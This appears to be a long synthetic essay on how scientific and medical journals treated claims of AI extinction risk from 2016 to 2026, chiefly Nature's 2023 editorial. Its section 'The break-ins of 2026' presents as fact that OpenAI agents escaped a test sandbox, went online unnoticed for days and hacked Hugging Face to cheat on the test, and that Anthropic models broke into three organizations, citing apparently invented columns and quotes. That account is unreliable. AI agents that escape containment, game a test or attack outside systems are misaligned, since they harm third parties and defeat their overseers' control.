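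They also reject the choice *Nature*'s editors had offered between present and emerging risks. Misinformation and algorithmic discrimination are already evident, they write, and dealing with both kinds of risk is "not a question of either/or" because the two often share mechanisms and solutions. Their research agenda includes reducing bias, representing the values of the many populations AI will affect, and assessing risk in its social context. Tegan Maharaj, a co-author, had spoken at Lazar's workshop six months earlier.

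Even so, the article mostly does not address Lazar and Nelson's question. In its account, governments set the limits on risk, experts and auditors check the safety cases, and developers answer for their claims. It mentions the populations affected by AI chiefly as people whose values a technical method should take into account. In the benefits example, the families would have a better-tested program and a legal claim against its maker, but they would still have no say in what the agency counted.

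The article describes itself as a "short consensus paper", meaning a consensus among its 25 authors. Its abstract says that researchers lack consensus on how extreme risks arise and how to manage them. Several of the authors disclosed ties to companies, including Jeff Clune, an adviser to Google DeepMind. These ties matter less because the authors gave reasons and did not ask readers to take their claims on trust. Some of the publicity was blunter than the article. A press release from the University of Oxford (2024) included a comment that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies do.

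### Policies that produce evidence

On 31 July 2025 *Science* published another Policy Forum, on evidence-based AI policy, by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 19 other specialists, including Alondra Nelson and Dawn Song. Song had also signed the extreme-risks article.

Bommasani's group sorted AI's dangers by how strong the evidence for them is. Scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and violations of privacy already cause harm. For large-scale job losses, AI-assisted hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control, the evidence is partial, though possibly growing, and experts' predictions differ widely. Governments therefore risk taking useless measures if they act early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. The group also warned that calls for more evidence can become an excuse for doing nothing, as when tobacco companies exploited inconclusive studies.

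They proposed that governments adopt policies that generate the missing evidence. Governments should encourage testing before release, make large developers disclose more about their safety practices, and monitor what AI does after people start using it. They should also legally protect independent researchers who probe models in good faith, because companies' terms of service can expose them to bans or lawsuits. The group also wanted governments to strengthen defences that help regardless of how capable AI becomes, such as better cybersecurity and checks by firms that sell biological materials, and to help a divided research community establish what it agrees on. It said explicitly that reducing AI's risks requires sociotechnical approaches, so by then Nelson's 2023 position had the support of several prominent computer scientists.

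This article and "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress," from 2024, are compatible, and both call for outside scrutiny and more disclosure. They differ on what should happen while the evidence is poor. The 2024 paper would require developers of frontier AI to show now that their systems are safe, while Bommasani's group concentrated on learning enough to choose the right measures and mostly left it to future work to decide which findings should lead to which responses.

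The second approach works best for harms that develop gradually and leave records. An incident database can show that a medical chatbot gives bad advice, and regulators can then correct the problem. The database could also record warning signs of a loss of control, such as a model evading its monitors during a test, but it would help little if the first clear case were irreversible. The group also wanted policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what existing technology already makes possible. That test is sensible when AI helps someone make a weapon, because people can compare its help with what an internet search provides, but there is no obvious comparison for a machine that escapes human control.

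*Science* has also published people who doubt how both sides frame the debate. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* opens by observing that arguments about AI tend to revolve around whether large models are intelligent, autonomous agents. It proposes the view in its title instead. If that view is right, the extreme-risks article starts from a doubtful picture of where the technology is heading, though a model that isn't an agent can still do harm if an institution uses it badly.

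### The journal's own editors

Outside authors wrote all four of these pieces. In his own writing about AI, *Science*'s editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, has focused on its effect on research and publishing. His first editorial of 2026 was about resisting "AI slop", according to the summary in *First Editorial of 2026* (Phelan, 2026). The editorial reviewed the journals' policies on AI and argued that the technology would allow scientists to do more if they chose the right uses for it. By August 2026 the journal had also published *AI in scientific publishing*, whose full title describes the results as slower, worse and more expensive. The piece mocks the "zealots" who promise an era without disease, drudgery or danger.

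Someone who doubts that AI will bring abundance could hold either view of extinction risk. A system could disappoint publishers and still be dangerous, or disappoint them because it will never be very capable. No editorial on catastrophic AI risk by *Science*'s own editors has been found for the period up to late 2026, though one may exist. If none does, the editors may think the danger is remote, may think it is grave but better left to specialists, or may have preferred to write about publishing.

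## Medical journals and specialist AI journals

Doctors took up the subject before *Nature* or *Science* did. McCoy, Federspiel and colleagues (2023) backed a moratorium on the most ambitious kind of AI and asked doctors to campaign for safer systems in *Threats by artificial intelligence to human health and human existence*, published in *BMJ Global Health* on 9 May, three weeks before the extinction statement. Eleven months later the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, from the same publisher, ran a paper criticizing "calamity thinking" about AI. Outside authors wrote both pieces and outside experts reviewed them, so neither is an editorial, and the publisher evidently took no position of its own.

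### The doctors' case for a moratorium

Two of the five authors held posts at International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985 for teaching politicians and the public about the medical consequences of nuclear war. BMJ Group's *Doctors and public health experts join calls for halt to AI R&D*, the press release for the article, sets out their argument in order.

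The paper starts with the misuse of narrow AI, meaning systems that do a limited range of tasks. Governments and other powerful groups can use personal data to manipulate voters and watch citizens, and at least 75 countries besides China were expanding AI surveillance. Manufacturers could cheaply mass-produce small drones that find and kill people without supervision. Automation could eliminate tens or hundreds of millions of jobs within a decade. This is a health problem because unemployment is linked to harmful drinking, depression and a higher risk of suicide, according to a passage of the paper quoted by Common Dreams.

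The paper discusses self-improving artificial general intelligence (AGI) only after that. It says that if people connected such a system to the internet, vehicles, robots and weapons, the system could harm or subjugate humans, "whether deliberately or not", and that this possibility "is real and has to be considered". The paper appeals to the precautionary principle, the rule that people should act against a serious danger before proof is complete, and calls on governments to prohibit certain types of AI and stop the development of self-improving AGI.

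The article has less evidence for its later claims. Researchers have studied unemployment and health for decades, but nobody has medical evidence about AGI, so the authors have to rely on computer scientists and philosophers. The threats also need different remedies, since a moratorium on self-improving AGI would not remove existing surveillance cameras or armed drones. The case for the moratorium therefore depends almost entirely on the argument about AGI, which is the least medical part of the article.

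The article discussed present harms as well as extinction. According to Taipei Times (2023), it covered errors, privacy and inequality in health care, and gave the example of an AI-driven pulse oximeter that overestimated blood oxygen in patients with darker skin, who then received too little treatment. The example is odd because ordinary oximeters, which shine light through the skin, have the same fault without AI.

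### The falling sky

*AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) opens with a Buddhist fable in which a fruit falls on a hare's head, the hare decides that the earth is ending, and other animals join its stampede until a lion tells them not to be afraid. The fable assumes what the paper would need to prove, because everyone who hears it knows that the earth isn't ending.

Jecker and colleagues first examine two groups raising the alarm, technology executives and longtermists. They argue that the executives have a conflict of interest because they have money at stake. Longtermists hold that improving the distant future is a key moral priority, which Jecker and colleagues say can justify sacrificing people alive today. They also say that neither group is diverse enough to speak for humanity. They add that nobody can calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe from past cases,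 so a frightening story gets more weight than it deserves and draws attention away from the harm AI does now.

The paper argues that people should also consider other threats to humanity's existence, such as nuclear weapons, climate change and drug-resistant infections, as well as AI's benefits and present harms. The benefits include two new antibiotics, halicin and abaucin, that researchers found with the help of AI. As an example of present harms, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race or gender in one preliminary study. The paper concludes that people should take existential risk seriously "alongside other urgent ethics concerns".

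The criticism of longtermism leaves much of the concern about extinction unanswered, because longtermism is only one of several reasons for it. Jecker and colleagues argue that people who never exist because AI has wiped out humanity are not wronged by never existing. Even if they are right, extinction would also kill about eight billion people who do exist, and a doctor can object to that without a theory about future generations. Huw Price counted only people alive now, and the abstract of the *BMJ Global Health* article doesn't appeal to future generations either.

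Their argument from consistency is better. If the other threats are at least as likely as AI to endanger humanity's existence, as they assume, it would be inconsistent to halt AI because of that danger while doing little about nuclear weapons. This is a reasonable complaint about some executives, but a government could also be consistent by doing more about nuclear weapons, as IPPNW has demanded since 1980. The assumption is also doubtful for drug-resistant infections, which kill many people every year but are unlikely to kill everyone.

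Any calculation should include the benefits, and a medical journal is well placed to insist on this. Suppose a one-year halt delayed treatments that would have saved a million lives. With eight billion people at risk, the halt would still save more lives than the delay lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. The figures are invented, but they show that lost cures can be a strong reason against a halt that does little for safety, though they don't automatically outweigh a large gain in safety.

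Nor did anyone need self-improving AGI to find halicin or abaucin. A moratorium on AGI alone would in principle allow such work to continue, and Jecker and colleagues concede this about narrow applications. They reply that in practice it might be impossible to tell which research is dangerous. That is a serious problem for anyone drafting the ban. (So-called effective accelerationists go much further and hold that stagnation is a greater danger than uncontrolled progress, according to *Science*'s editorial *The paradox of AI accelerationism and the promise of public interest AI* (2025).)

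The publicity made both medical papers sound more extreme than they were. BMJ Group's headline reported a call to halt AI research and development until it was regulated, but the article's abstract asked for a moratorium only on self-improving AGI. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* said that projections of distant disaster "do a disservice to the public". In *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a blog post for the journal, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) wrote that the remedy for AI's problems was not to look to the distant future. People who read only the publicity would probably not realise that their paper recommends taking existential risk seriously.

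### The replies in the Journal of Medical Ethics

The paper drew several responses from other scholars. *A Sleight of Hand* (Tumilty, 2024), a supportive commentary, shares its title image with *Nature*'s editorial. The trick Tumilty describes is an ethical calculation in which uncertain benefits for an unlimited number of future people outweigh concrete harms to people alive now. She finds it suspicious that the result so often serves the status and profits of whoever does the calculation. Her objection, like the paper's own criticism of longtermism, doesn't apply to an argument that counts only people alive now.

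Another commentary accepted that extinction attracts unusual attention but said this hadn't brought a matching share of money or practical work. It suggested using the attention to interest people in AI ethics as a whole. If its description is right, talk of extinction has harmed other work less than Jecker and colleagues feared. The description would also be awkward for people who worry about extinction, because a year of alarming headlines would have brought them very little funding or practical work.

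*Artificial Intelligence, Existential Risk and Equity* (Law, Syropoulos and Earp, 2024) took a middle position. The three-page piece may have been an editorial rather than an outside commentary. According to a summary on an ethics blog, it proposed a "multigenerational bioethics" that would weigh the needs of present and future people and draw on several ethical traditions. Few people in the dispute would object to that, but they disagree about how much money and political effort should go to present people and how much to future people.

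Jecker and colleagues published a second piece in September 2024. Its title, *Stoking fears of AI X-Risk (while forgetting justice here and now)*, suggests that the replies had not softened their position.

### What doctors know about catastrophe

Richard Armitage, a general practitioner at the University of Nottingham, gives the most ambitious account of what doctors could contribute. *Artificial General Intelligence and Its Threat to Public Health* (Armitage, 2025), an outside article in another medical journal, divides the danger into misuse by people and misalignment, in which a system pursues its goals in harmful ways. In one of his examples, an AGI told to improve maternal health forces women to be sterilized so that none becomes pregnant. He wants health professionals to form a coalition like International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), because they have the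 public's trust, experience in explaining risks, and colleagues in every country.

The comparison with IPPNW makes the AI campaign look better grounded than it is, because doctors could be specific about the harm a nuclear war would do. The joint editorial by Abbasi and colleagues estimates that 250 of the world's 13,000 nuclear weapons could kill 120 million people outright and put two billion at risk of famine. Those figures are based on known weapons, known effects on the body and models of how soot affects harvests. Nobody can produce a comparable casualty estimate for AGI, because nobody knows what it would do.

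Doctors contribute most when a danger from AI involves something they already study. They can assess an engineered virus, the health effects of mass unemployment, or what happens to patients when a cyberattack shuts down a hospital. Judging whether a future model will resist being switched off is a job for computer scientists. A doctor who tells the public that it will is repeating their judgement with the authority of medicine, so the warning shouldn't count as an independent opinion.

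An outside article from May 2024, *Artificial intelligence challenges in the face of biological threats*, shows how easily risk estimates can be misreported. It cites the philosopher Toby Ord for an "imminent" existential catastrophe with a probability of 16.67%. Ord's figure was a rough personal estimate of one in six for all causes combined over the next century, and the two decimal places make it look more precise than it was.

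Public health also has a useful way of breaking a risk down, which Jecker and colleagues borrow from hazard analysis:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

In an epidemic, the hazard is roughly the virus, exposure is people's contact with it, and vulnerability is their lack of immunity. Halving all three would cut the risk to an eighth, and officials can work on each without knowing exactly how likely an epidemic is. For AI, Jecker and colleagues suggest a safety culture to reduce hazard, building in safety early to reduce exposure, and preparing for crises to reduce vulnerability. The method suits AI-assisted cyberattacks well, since hospitals can make themselves less vulnerable by keeping backups. It is much less helpful against a system that can reach everyone and nobody can resist, because then only the hazard can be reduced.

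Even a sound medical case may not persuade many doctors to act. According to Advisory Board (2023), McCoy told a news outlet that anticipating AI's effects was "a collective policy and systems issue" and not something clinicians could do individually. Lee, Kellis and colleagues (2025) write in *Why and How Should Physicians Mitigate Threats of Nuclear War?* that most physicians don't see reducing even the nuclear threat as part of their professional duties. Physicians would presumably be less likely still to see reducing the threat from AI as one of those duties.

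### Medical editorials on human survival

Medical editors are willing to write about the end of humanity. Abbasi and colleagues warned in 2023 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could threaten "the survival of humanity", and asked professional associations to tell their members about the danger. The editorial appeared within months of the AI warnings but doesn't mention AI. *Ending nuclear weapons, before they end us* (Abbasi, 2025) called for the World Health Organization to have a mandate to address the nuclear threat.

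The American Medical Association's *AMA Journal of Ethics* went further in August 2025 with a whole issue on human extinction and health care. In the opening editorial, *Existential Health Care Ethics*, Kellis (2025) calls threats of extinction "real, neglected, poorly managed when addressed" and says health professionals should use their moral and social authority against them. Yet the editorial is as hostile to longtermism as anything in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*. Kellis accuses some longtermists and existential risk scholars of work that perpetuates inequality and harmful eugenics.

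Kellis accepts the concern about extinction but rejects a philosophy that many people associate with it. The editorial refers to "emerging technologies" without naming AI, so it does not judge the extinction statement. It shows, however, that a medical editor can regard extinction as a proper subject for the profession and still distrust some of the people who popularized it.

No editorial on catastrophic AI risk has turned up in *The Lancet* or *The BMJ* for 2023 to 2026, though one may exist. As with *Science*, the lack of an editorial doesn't show what the editors think. Doctors who campaign against nuclear war have since begun to link its dangers with those of AI. In July 2026 a co-founder of IPPNW told a Vatican assembly that combining AI with nuclear weapons creates "an immediate, worldwide danger", according to Peace and Health Blog's *Humanity must summon the moral courage to prevail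 against the danger* (2026). A government that trusted software with its missiles would create that danger even without superintelligence.

### Near and distant dangers in an AI journal

The best-known contribution from a specialist AI journal predates all of this. In January 2019 *Nature Machine Intelligence*, from the publisher of *Nature*, published a comment by Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, titled "Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI". They thought it was a mistake for debate about AI's effects to be split between a camp concerned with present harms and one concerned with much more capable future systems. ÓhÉigeartaigh worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Price had co-founded, so the comment isn't independent of Price's side in his later quarrel with *Nature*.

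Their central point is that present decisions constrain later ones. Suppose a health ministry buys diagnostic software from a company that forbids outside inspection. Hospitals train their staff on it, store their records in its format and discard their old equipment. Ten years later the company offers a far more capable system, and the ministry wants auditors to check whether it evades human control. But the contract doesn't allow inspection, few people know how to do it, and changing supplier would take years. If the ministry had insisted on inspections at the start, even if only to catch biased diagnoses, it would now have the right to inspect and people trained to do it.

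In this example, a measure against bias also helps prepare for a larger danger, so even someone who cares only about extinction has a reason to support it. Jecker and colleagues accept a version of this link, since they say AI-generated misinformation could worsen pandemics and slow action on climate change.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's argument for cooperation between the two camps is strongest for decisions that are hard to reverse. A company can't recall a powerful model once it has released it for anyone to download, whereas a parliament can amend a bad law on hiring software. The argument is weaker as a guide to spending. Removing errors from one hospital's patient records helps its patients, but it will probably do nothing to control a future AGI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh did not settle what either camp should give up when funding is short.

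For 2023 to 2026, no editorial on catastrophic risk has turned up from the editors of *Nature Machine Intelligence* or in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main American society for computer scientists.

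## Whether Nature changed its position

In June 2023, *Nature*'s editors told readers to stop talking about an AI doomsday. The journal has since published several pieces about much more powerful AI, one of which mentions that such AI might destroy humanity. Even so, most of what the editors have published since then is compatible with what they wrote in 2023.

A change of position could mean treating extinction as a serious possibility, withdrawing the claim that discussing it is a distraction, or asking for different rules. Nature could do any of these explicitly or by implication.

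| Test | Clear change | Weaker sign |
|---|---|---|
| Is extinction a serious possibility? | The editors say in their own voice that AI might cause it | They report that respected researchers think so |
| Does the journal withdraw the distraction claim? | The editors say that discussing extinction need not set back work on present harms | They mention both kinds of danger together without complaint |
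| Does the journal ask for different rules? | They ask for measures that make sense mainly if AI could be catastrophic, such as a power to halt the development of frontier AI | They ask for more regulation of AI in general |

A piece can pass one test and fail the others. Someone may think extinction quite possible and still believe that talking about it does more harm than good, and a government worried only about fraud and deepfakes could want a global treaty on AI. Only editorials count as *Nature*'s position, because letters and news features carry other people's views. For example, the editors printed Price and Connelly's critical letter in October 2023, which shows only that they were willing to publish a disagreement.

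### What the editors wrote in 2016

The 2023 editorial changed *Nature*'s position. *Anticipating artificial intelligence*, a *Nature* editorial from April 2016, defended a loose group of people worried about AI, including Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, had called them "alarmists" and given them its mocking "Luddite award". The editorial said that machines better than people at everything could improve themselves beyond human control, that their interests might conflict with ours, and that this "extreme scenario" "cannot be discounted".

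This passes the first test more clearly than anything *Nature* is known to have published since. "Cannot be discounted" is a modest claim that gives no probability, but the editors made it in their own voice. Critics looked for this concession in 2023 and did not find it.

The editors quickly moved on from the extreme scenario, though, saying it would be misleading to treat every concern about AI as a concern about that. They defended Musk and Hawking partly by turning to more immediate risks, such as mass surveillance, attacks on cities and industries that depend too heavily on AI, and weapons that decide by themselves whom to kill. In passages that BioEdge quotes, they also worried about permanent mass unemployment and about inequality along lines of class, race and gender.

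These priorities are close to those of 2023. But in 2016 the editors treated the nearer risks as additional reasons to worry about AI, and by 2023 they treated them as reasons to stop talking about the more distant danger of losing control. Their tone had changed too. In 2016 they rebuked the think tank for sneering at "feverish hand-wringing about a looming artificial intelligence apocalypse", but seven years later they were themselves writing about "fearmongering narratives".

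One possible explanation is that different people were in charge. Philip Campbell, who had called *Nature*'s editorials "the voice of the publication", stepped down as editor-in-chief in 2018. Unsigned editorials read as if one person wrote them all, but his successors may never have looked up what the journal had published about AI.

The people giving the warnings had changed as well. In 2016 the best known was Hawking, and a think tank that promotes technology was mocking him. By 2023 the heads of AI laboratories were issuing the warnings. An editor who distrusts the technology industry might well side with the alarmists in 2016 and against them in 2023. This explanation fits the 2023 remarks about investment, though not perfectly, because Musk already had a stake in the subject in 2016, having co-founded OpenAI a few months earlier. Even if it explains the editors' attitude, it doesn't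 justify it, because AI had become much more capable by 2023, and the scenario they could not discount in 2016 had, if anything, become harder to discount.

The 2016 editorial makes what Price and Connelly called a "serious failure of judgement" harder to excuse. A journal that has said a danger can't be discounted should explain what has changed before treating it as a distraction. The passages that critics have quoted from the 2023 editorial contain no such explanation.

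### Pieces about more powerful AI

The next relevant editorial, *More-powerful AI is coming. Academia and industry must oversee it*, appeared on 12 December 2024. It notes that companies want to give machines human-level intelligence. According to its summary, the results will be safest and best if scientists in universities and companies oversee the work together.

The title is a small departure from 2023, because the editors had told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI" and were now talking about it themselves. But they had objected to a particular story, in which future AI destroys humanity, and a person can expect much more powerful AI without believing it, so the summary doesn't pass the first test.

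The proposal about oversight is more surprising, because the editors had complained in 2023 that executives and technologists dominated the debate. The 2024 summary gives industry scientists a share in overseeing their employers' products and mentions no one outside science. This differs from the 2023 position on who should be involved and is, if anything, friendlier to the companies. It may also be more practical, because by 2024 only companies had the computing power to build the most capable models, and outsiders can't easily oversee systems they can't access.

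*Nature*'s *China is leading the world on AI governance* (2025) is the piece that mentions extinction. It is probably an editorial, since it refers to what "*Nature* reported last week" and tells governments what to do. It says AI could worsen inequality, help criminals and spread misinformation, and adds that some prominent researchers "even argue that superintelligent AI could one day destroy humanity".

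The case that Nature changed its mind depends heavily on that sentence. The word "prominent" gives the researchers some standing, and Nature would probably not have used it if it still thought they were fearmongers. But "some" and "argue" attribute the claim to the researchers without endorsing it, and "even" presents it as one of the more extreme worries about AI. The sentence is a weaker sign on the first test. It is more respectful of the possibility than the 2023 editorial was, but expresses less conviction than the 2016 one.

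The piece is more relevant to the distraction claim. It lists extinction alongside inequality, crime and misinformation as reasons to create a new international body. The other dangers already supported that case, so the editors had no need to include extinction if they still believed that any mention of it draws attention from present harms. However, they could consistently believe that months of headlines about extinction do harm but a single sentence does not.

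China had proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization to coordinate the regulation of AI. *Nature*'s piece says that establishing it is in every country's interest and that governments "should get on board". Many of the companies that make the most powerful models are based in the United States, which had no national rules for AI, only a patchwork of state laws. It expected companies to police themselves while competing relentlessly with each other.

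Asking for an international body goes further than anything critics and supporters have quoted from the 2023 editorial, which called for governments to enforce existing laws and write new ones. But it doesn't show that the editors had come to fear extinction. In 2023 they were already worried that nations would race each other to develop AI and AI-powered weapons. An international body is an obvious remedy for such a race, so they could have asked for one then without changing their view of extinction risk.

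Given China's priorities, support for its plan is also weak evidence of a belief that AI could cause human extinction. *Nature*'s *China wants to lead the world on AI regulation*, apparently the news report the other piece relied on, describes a Chinese industry that emphasizes openly released models and economic uses of AI more than artificial general intelligence. A body shaped by that industry might focus on technical standards and access to technology. According to the same report, people who want a binding agreement between governments compare it to the regimes for nuclear power and aviation. The comparison is theirs rather than the journal's, and they face many hurdles, which they may also acknowledge.

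The piece with the strongest title, *This must be the year the world comes together on AI safety* (2026), came a few weeks later. It appeared on page 7 of *Nature*'s first volume of the year and is also very probably an editorial. It opens with figures from Stanford University's annual AI Index, according to which countries passed at least 30 AI-related laws in 2023 and another 40 in 2024. Lawmakers were most active in Europe, East Asia and the Pacific, and individual American states, while poorer countries had done relatively little. The American federal government was cancelling work on AI policy and challenging the states' laws.

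The phrase "AI safety" in the title doesn't prove that Nature had conceded anything in the argument about extinction, because the term had become too broad. The opening describes the problem as uneven lawmaking and doesn't specify which danger the laws should address.

The figures are more interesting as evidence about the editors' earlier claim that doomsday talk weakens arguments for regulation. The journal later reported that the number of new laws rose by a third in the year after the extinction statement. This doesn't refute the claim, since legislatures might have passed 60 laws without the talk of extinction, and a count gives equal weight to a ban on deepfakes and a minor change to a procurement rule. Still, if such talk weakened the case for regulation, the effect was too small to stop the number of new laws from growing.

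In April 2026, *Nature* published a news feature titled "AI doom warnings are getting louder. Are they realistic?", a question the 2023 editorial had not addressed. Because the feature is reporting rather than an editorial, it doesn't state the journal's position, and the people quoted in it speak only for themselves. At most, it shows that *Nature*'s reporters could still cover the subject after the 2023 editorial.

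### What the lack of a retraction proves

On this evidence, *Nature* changed its position slightly on the first test and more on the third, where it moved from national laws to a global body. It is not known to have commented on the distraction claim since 2023.

That silence is weak evidence that the editors still believe the claim. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that they have abandoned it. She also thinks that journals announce only one in ten of their changes of opinion, because editors rarely like to say in print that an old editorial was wrong. Silence is then 90% likely if the editors have abandoned the claim and certain if they haven't, so it should lower her estimate that they abandoned it from 50% to about 47%. The numbers are made up, but any reader who thinks such announcements are rare should reach a similar result.

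A scientist who looks up *Nature*'s position on human extinction from AI will find a 2023 editorial and nothing equally direct that contradicts it. The editors may have changed their minds in private, but unless they publish a correction, the editorial remains their clearest statement on the subject.

The two newer pieces also appeared when support for international rules had grown among people with quite different fears, so a journal could call for such rules without deciding who was right about extinction. In doing so, the editors addressed the lack of global regulation that Price and Connelly had pointed out, but not the rest of their complaint.

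### The break-ins of 2026

Events in July 2026 challenged the distinction between present and future AI risks. AI agents running on two OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Loss of control*, an August column in the newspaper DT Next, reports that the agents were supposed to have no internet access but used the internet unnoticed for days. No one had told them to attack another company, and they apparently did it to cheat on the test. Anthropic then reviewed its own systems and admitted that its models had broken into three outside organizations.

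Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the security breach the first he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused training, and Altman said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to strengthen its defences. In the same week, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including senior executives, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). This request is more cautious than the pause letter's because it doesn't say when development should slow. Some signatories went further, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the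 coming growth in machine intelligence to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

A second wave of warnings followed in September, after a 27-year-old researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without better alignment methods, which are ways to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Axios explains that inside an AI laboratory, a figure like 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but other people hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce that the next generation of aircraft had a one in ten chance of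 ending in catastrophe.

No *Nature* editorial from August to early October 2026 has turned up about the break-ins or the calls for a slower pace, although one may exist. The events are relevant to the 2023 argument either way.

The break-ins make it harder to separate tomorrow's AI from today's. A system had pursued a goal in a way its makers did not intend and had got past the controls meant to contain it. Many of the people worried about extinction had predicted this sort of failure for years, and critics had called it science fiction. But the agents attacked some companies' computers to get a better test score, which is very far from causing human extinction. An editor who still held the 2023 view could reasonably call the break-ins a present harm with identifiable victims and demand that governments enforce the laws against hacking, without mentioning doomsday.

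The editors' suspicion of company executives is harder to maintain in its original form. Critics asked in 2023 why people who claimed to fear their own products kept building them. OpenAI has now paused some of that work, and because a pause costs money, it is somewhat better evidence of real concern than a signature. It isn't conclusive, because the company had just suffered an embarrassing security failure and had good reasons to pause even if nobody there worried about extinction.

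The editors worried that doomsday talk drives countries to compete. That worry looks better in hindsight, although not quite in the way they meant. In September 2026, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted a Treasury official in Washington who rejected a slowdown with the words "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Here the rivalry already exists, and the official uses it as a reason to ignore the warnings. Describing AI as powerful enough to end civilization may still make each government more determined not to come second, but this quotation can't show whether the talk or the rivalry came first.

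In contrast to *Nature*'s silence, the DT Next columnist changed position publicly. In May the columnist had met Nate Soares, co-author of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, but decided not to write about it. Unemployment and the politics of data centres seemed more pressing, and an article about extinction seemed premature at best and "scaremongering" at worst. After the break-ins, the columnist described this earlier judgement, said which events had shaken it and took up Soares's argument. A journalist's column carries far less authority than a *Nature* editorial, but this one makes clear what changed and why.

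### Philip Ball's case against the warnings

The science writer Philip Ball is usually described as a former editor at *Nature*, but former editors don't speak for the journal. He wrote his recent articles for other magazines under his own name, so they are not evidence of *Nature*'s thinking. They are worth reading because they defend something close to the 2023 position with full knowledge of what happened in 2026.

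Ball (2026) makes the distraction claim outright in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, a column in The New World. He wants urgent laws against fraud, AI-generated child abuse images, copyright breaches and deepfakes that undermine democracy. He cites the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe, who says that talk of existential threats may, intentionally or not, create a smokescreen for such dangers. Ball shows that the harms he lists as neglected are serious, which hardly anyone on the other side denies, but he doesn't measure whether talk of existential threats distracts from them.

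Ball is fairer than *Nature*'s editors were in that he thinks Coxon and Hubinger are sincere and doubts that the alarm is purely a cynical marketing ploy. His essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in *Prospect* on 7 October, suggests that the industry spent years cultivating a myth of super-smart men who build things nobody else can understand, and now seems to believe it. This explanation accounts for the warnings without accusing anyone of lying. It also makes them hard to test, since someone who believes a myth would sound as sincere as someone who has noticed a real danger.

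Ball's criticism of the news coverage is mostly right. Interviewers rarely asked how Hubinger had arrived at his 10%, and when CNN asked Coxon how extinction might happen, he pointed to the Hugging Face break-in, about which he had no inside knowledge. Coxon's resignation showed the public that he was worried, but it provided no new evidence about AI. Ball is just as dismissive of Demis Hassabis's optimistic forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade, which leaves people who develop drugs despairing.

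But Ball goes too far when he says that Hubinger's number seems plucked out of thin air, "which is not how probabilities work". Rough judgement is often all anyone has for an unprecedented event, and a figure near zero depends on it as much as 10% does. In *Prospect*, Ball says the real counter-argument concerns the framing and not the numbers. His argument has the same gap as *Nature*'s editorial, because describing a danger differently doesn't show that it is small.

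Ball's best argument is that the language used to describe the OpenAI agents hides the company's responsibility. Reporters said the agents had "gone rogue", as if they were criminals, and an outside report on the break-in described agents as recruiters and coordinators working on research projects. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom he quotes, points out that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. The operators could have shut the agents down at any time if they had been paying attention. In her view, the company simply lacked proper security.

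This account seems to conflict with the one in DT Next, in which the agents broke out by exploiting weaknesses that OpenAI's staff had missed. Both can be true, since a weakness nobody noticed is also a route somebody accidentally left open, but the accounts differ on who is to blame.

Mitchell's point about shutting the agents down is less reassuring than Ball makes it sound. An off switch protects people only if somebody notices it is needed, and for days nobody did. A company that makes this mistake with agents pursuing a good test score might also make it with a more capable system that does greater damage. A journal could accept Ball's whole account of who was responsible and still conclude that governments need strict security rules for frontier AI, partly because the next failure might be much worse.

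## Whether editors affected the concern's legitimacy among researchers

Some readers of *Nature*'s June 2023 editorial decide what to study, which papers to accept and whom to hire or fund. If the editorial influenced those decisions, it affected research on extinction risk, even if its argument was weak. The same is true of the articles in *Science*.

A concern is legitimate among researchers if they accept it as a proper subject for scientific work, funding and publication. They can accept this without believing that the risk is real. An astronomer may think it very unlikely that an asteroid will hit the earth this century and still want colleagues to look for one. Legitimacy is also different from success in getting papers published and grants approved, since a researcher may fail to get funding for a topic that her colleagues accept.

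### What an editorial could change

*Nature*'s editors gave no reasons for thinking extinction improbable, but they could still have influenced readers who don't follow AI. A chemist who sees the word "fearmongering" in *Nature* may assume that sensible people have looked into the risk and found no cause for concern.

An editorial can also affect what researchers think is respectable, without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. A doctoral student might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% but choose another topic because she expects a hiring committee to regard the subject as science fiction. If many students do the same, the subject looks unpopular, which puts off the next group of students. The Center for AI Safety was trying to reverse this process when it wrote that it wanted to make experts' concern common knowledge.

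Authors who think *Nature*'s editors consider extinction a distraction may also send their work on it elsewhere, and the editors could then say truthfully that they receive little good work on the subject. This matters less in AI than in biology, because AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, and *Nature*'s editors have no say in what those conferences accept.

The editorial could also influence research through policymakers. An official who has read it might move £5 million from research on loss of control to audits of hiring software. Laboratories would then shift to the funded work even if no scientist had changed her mind.

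### What AI researchers say

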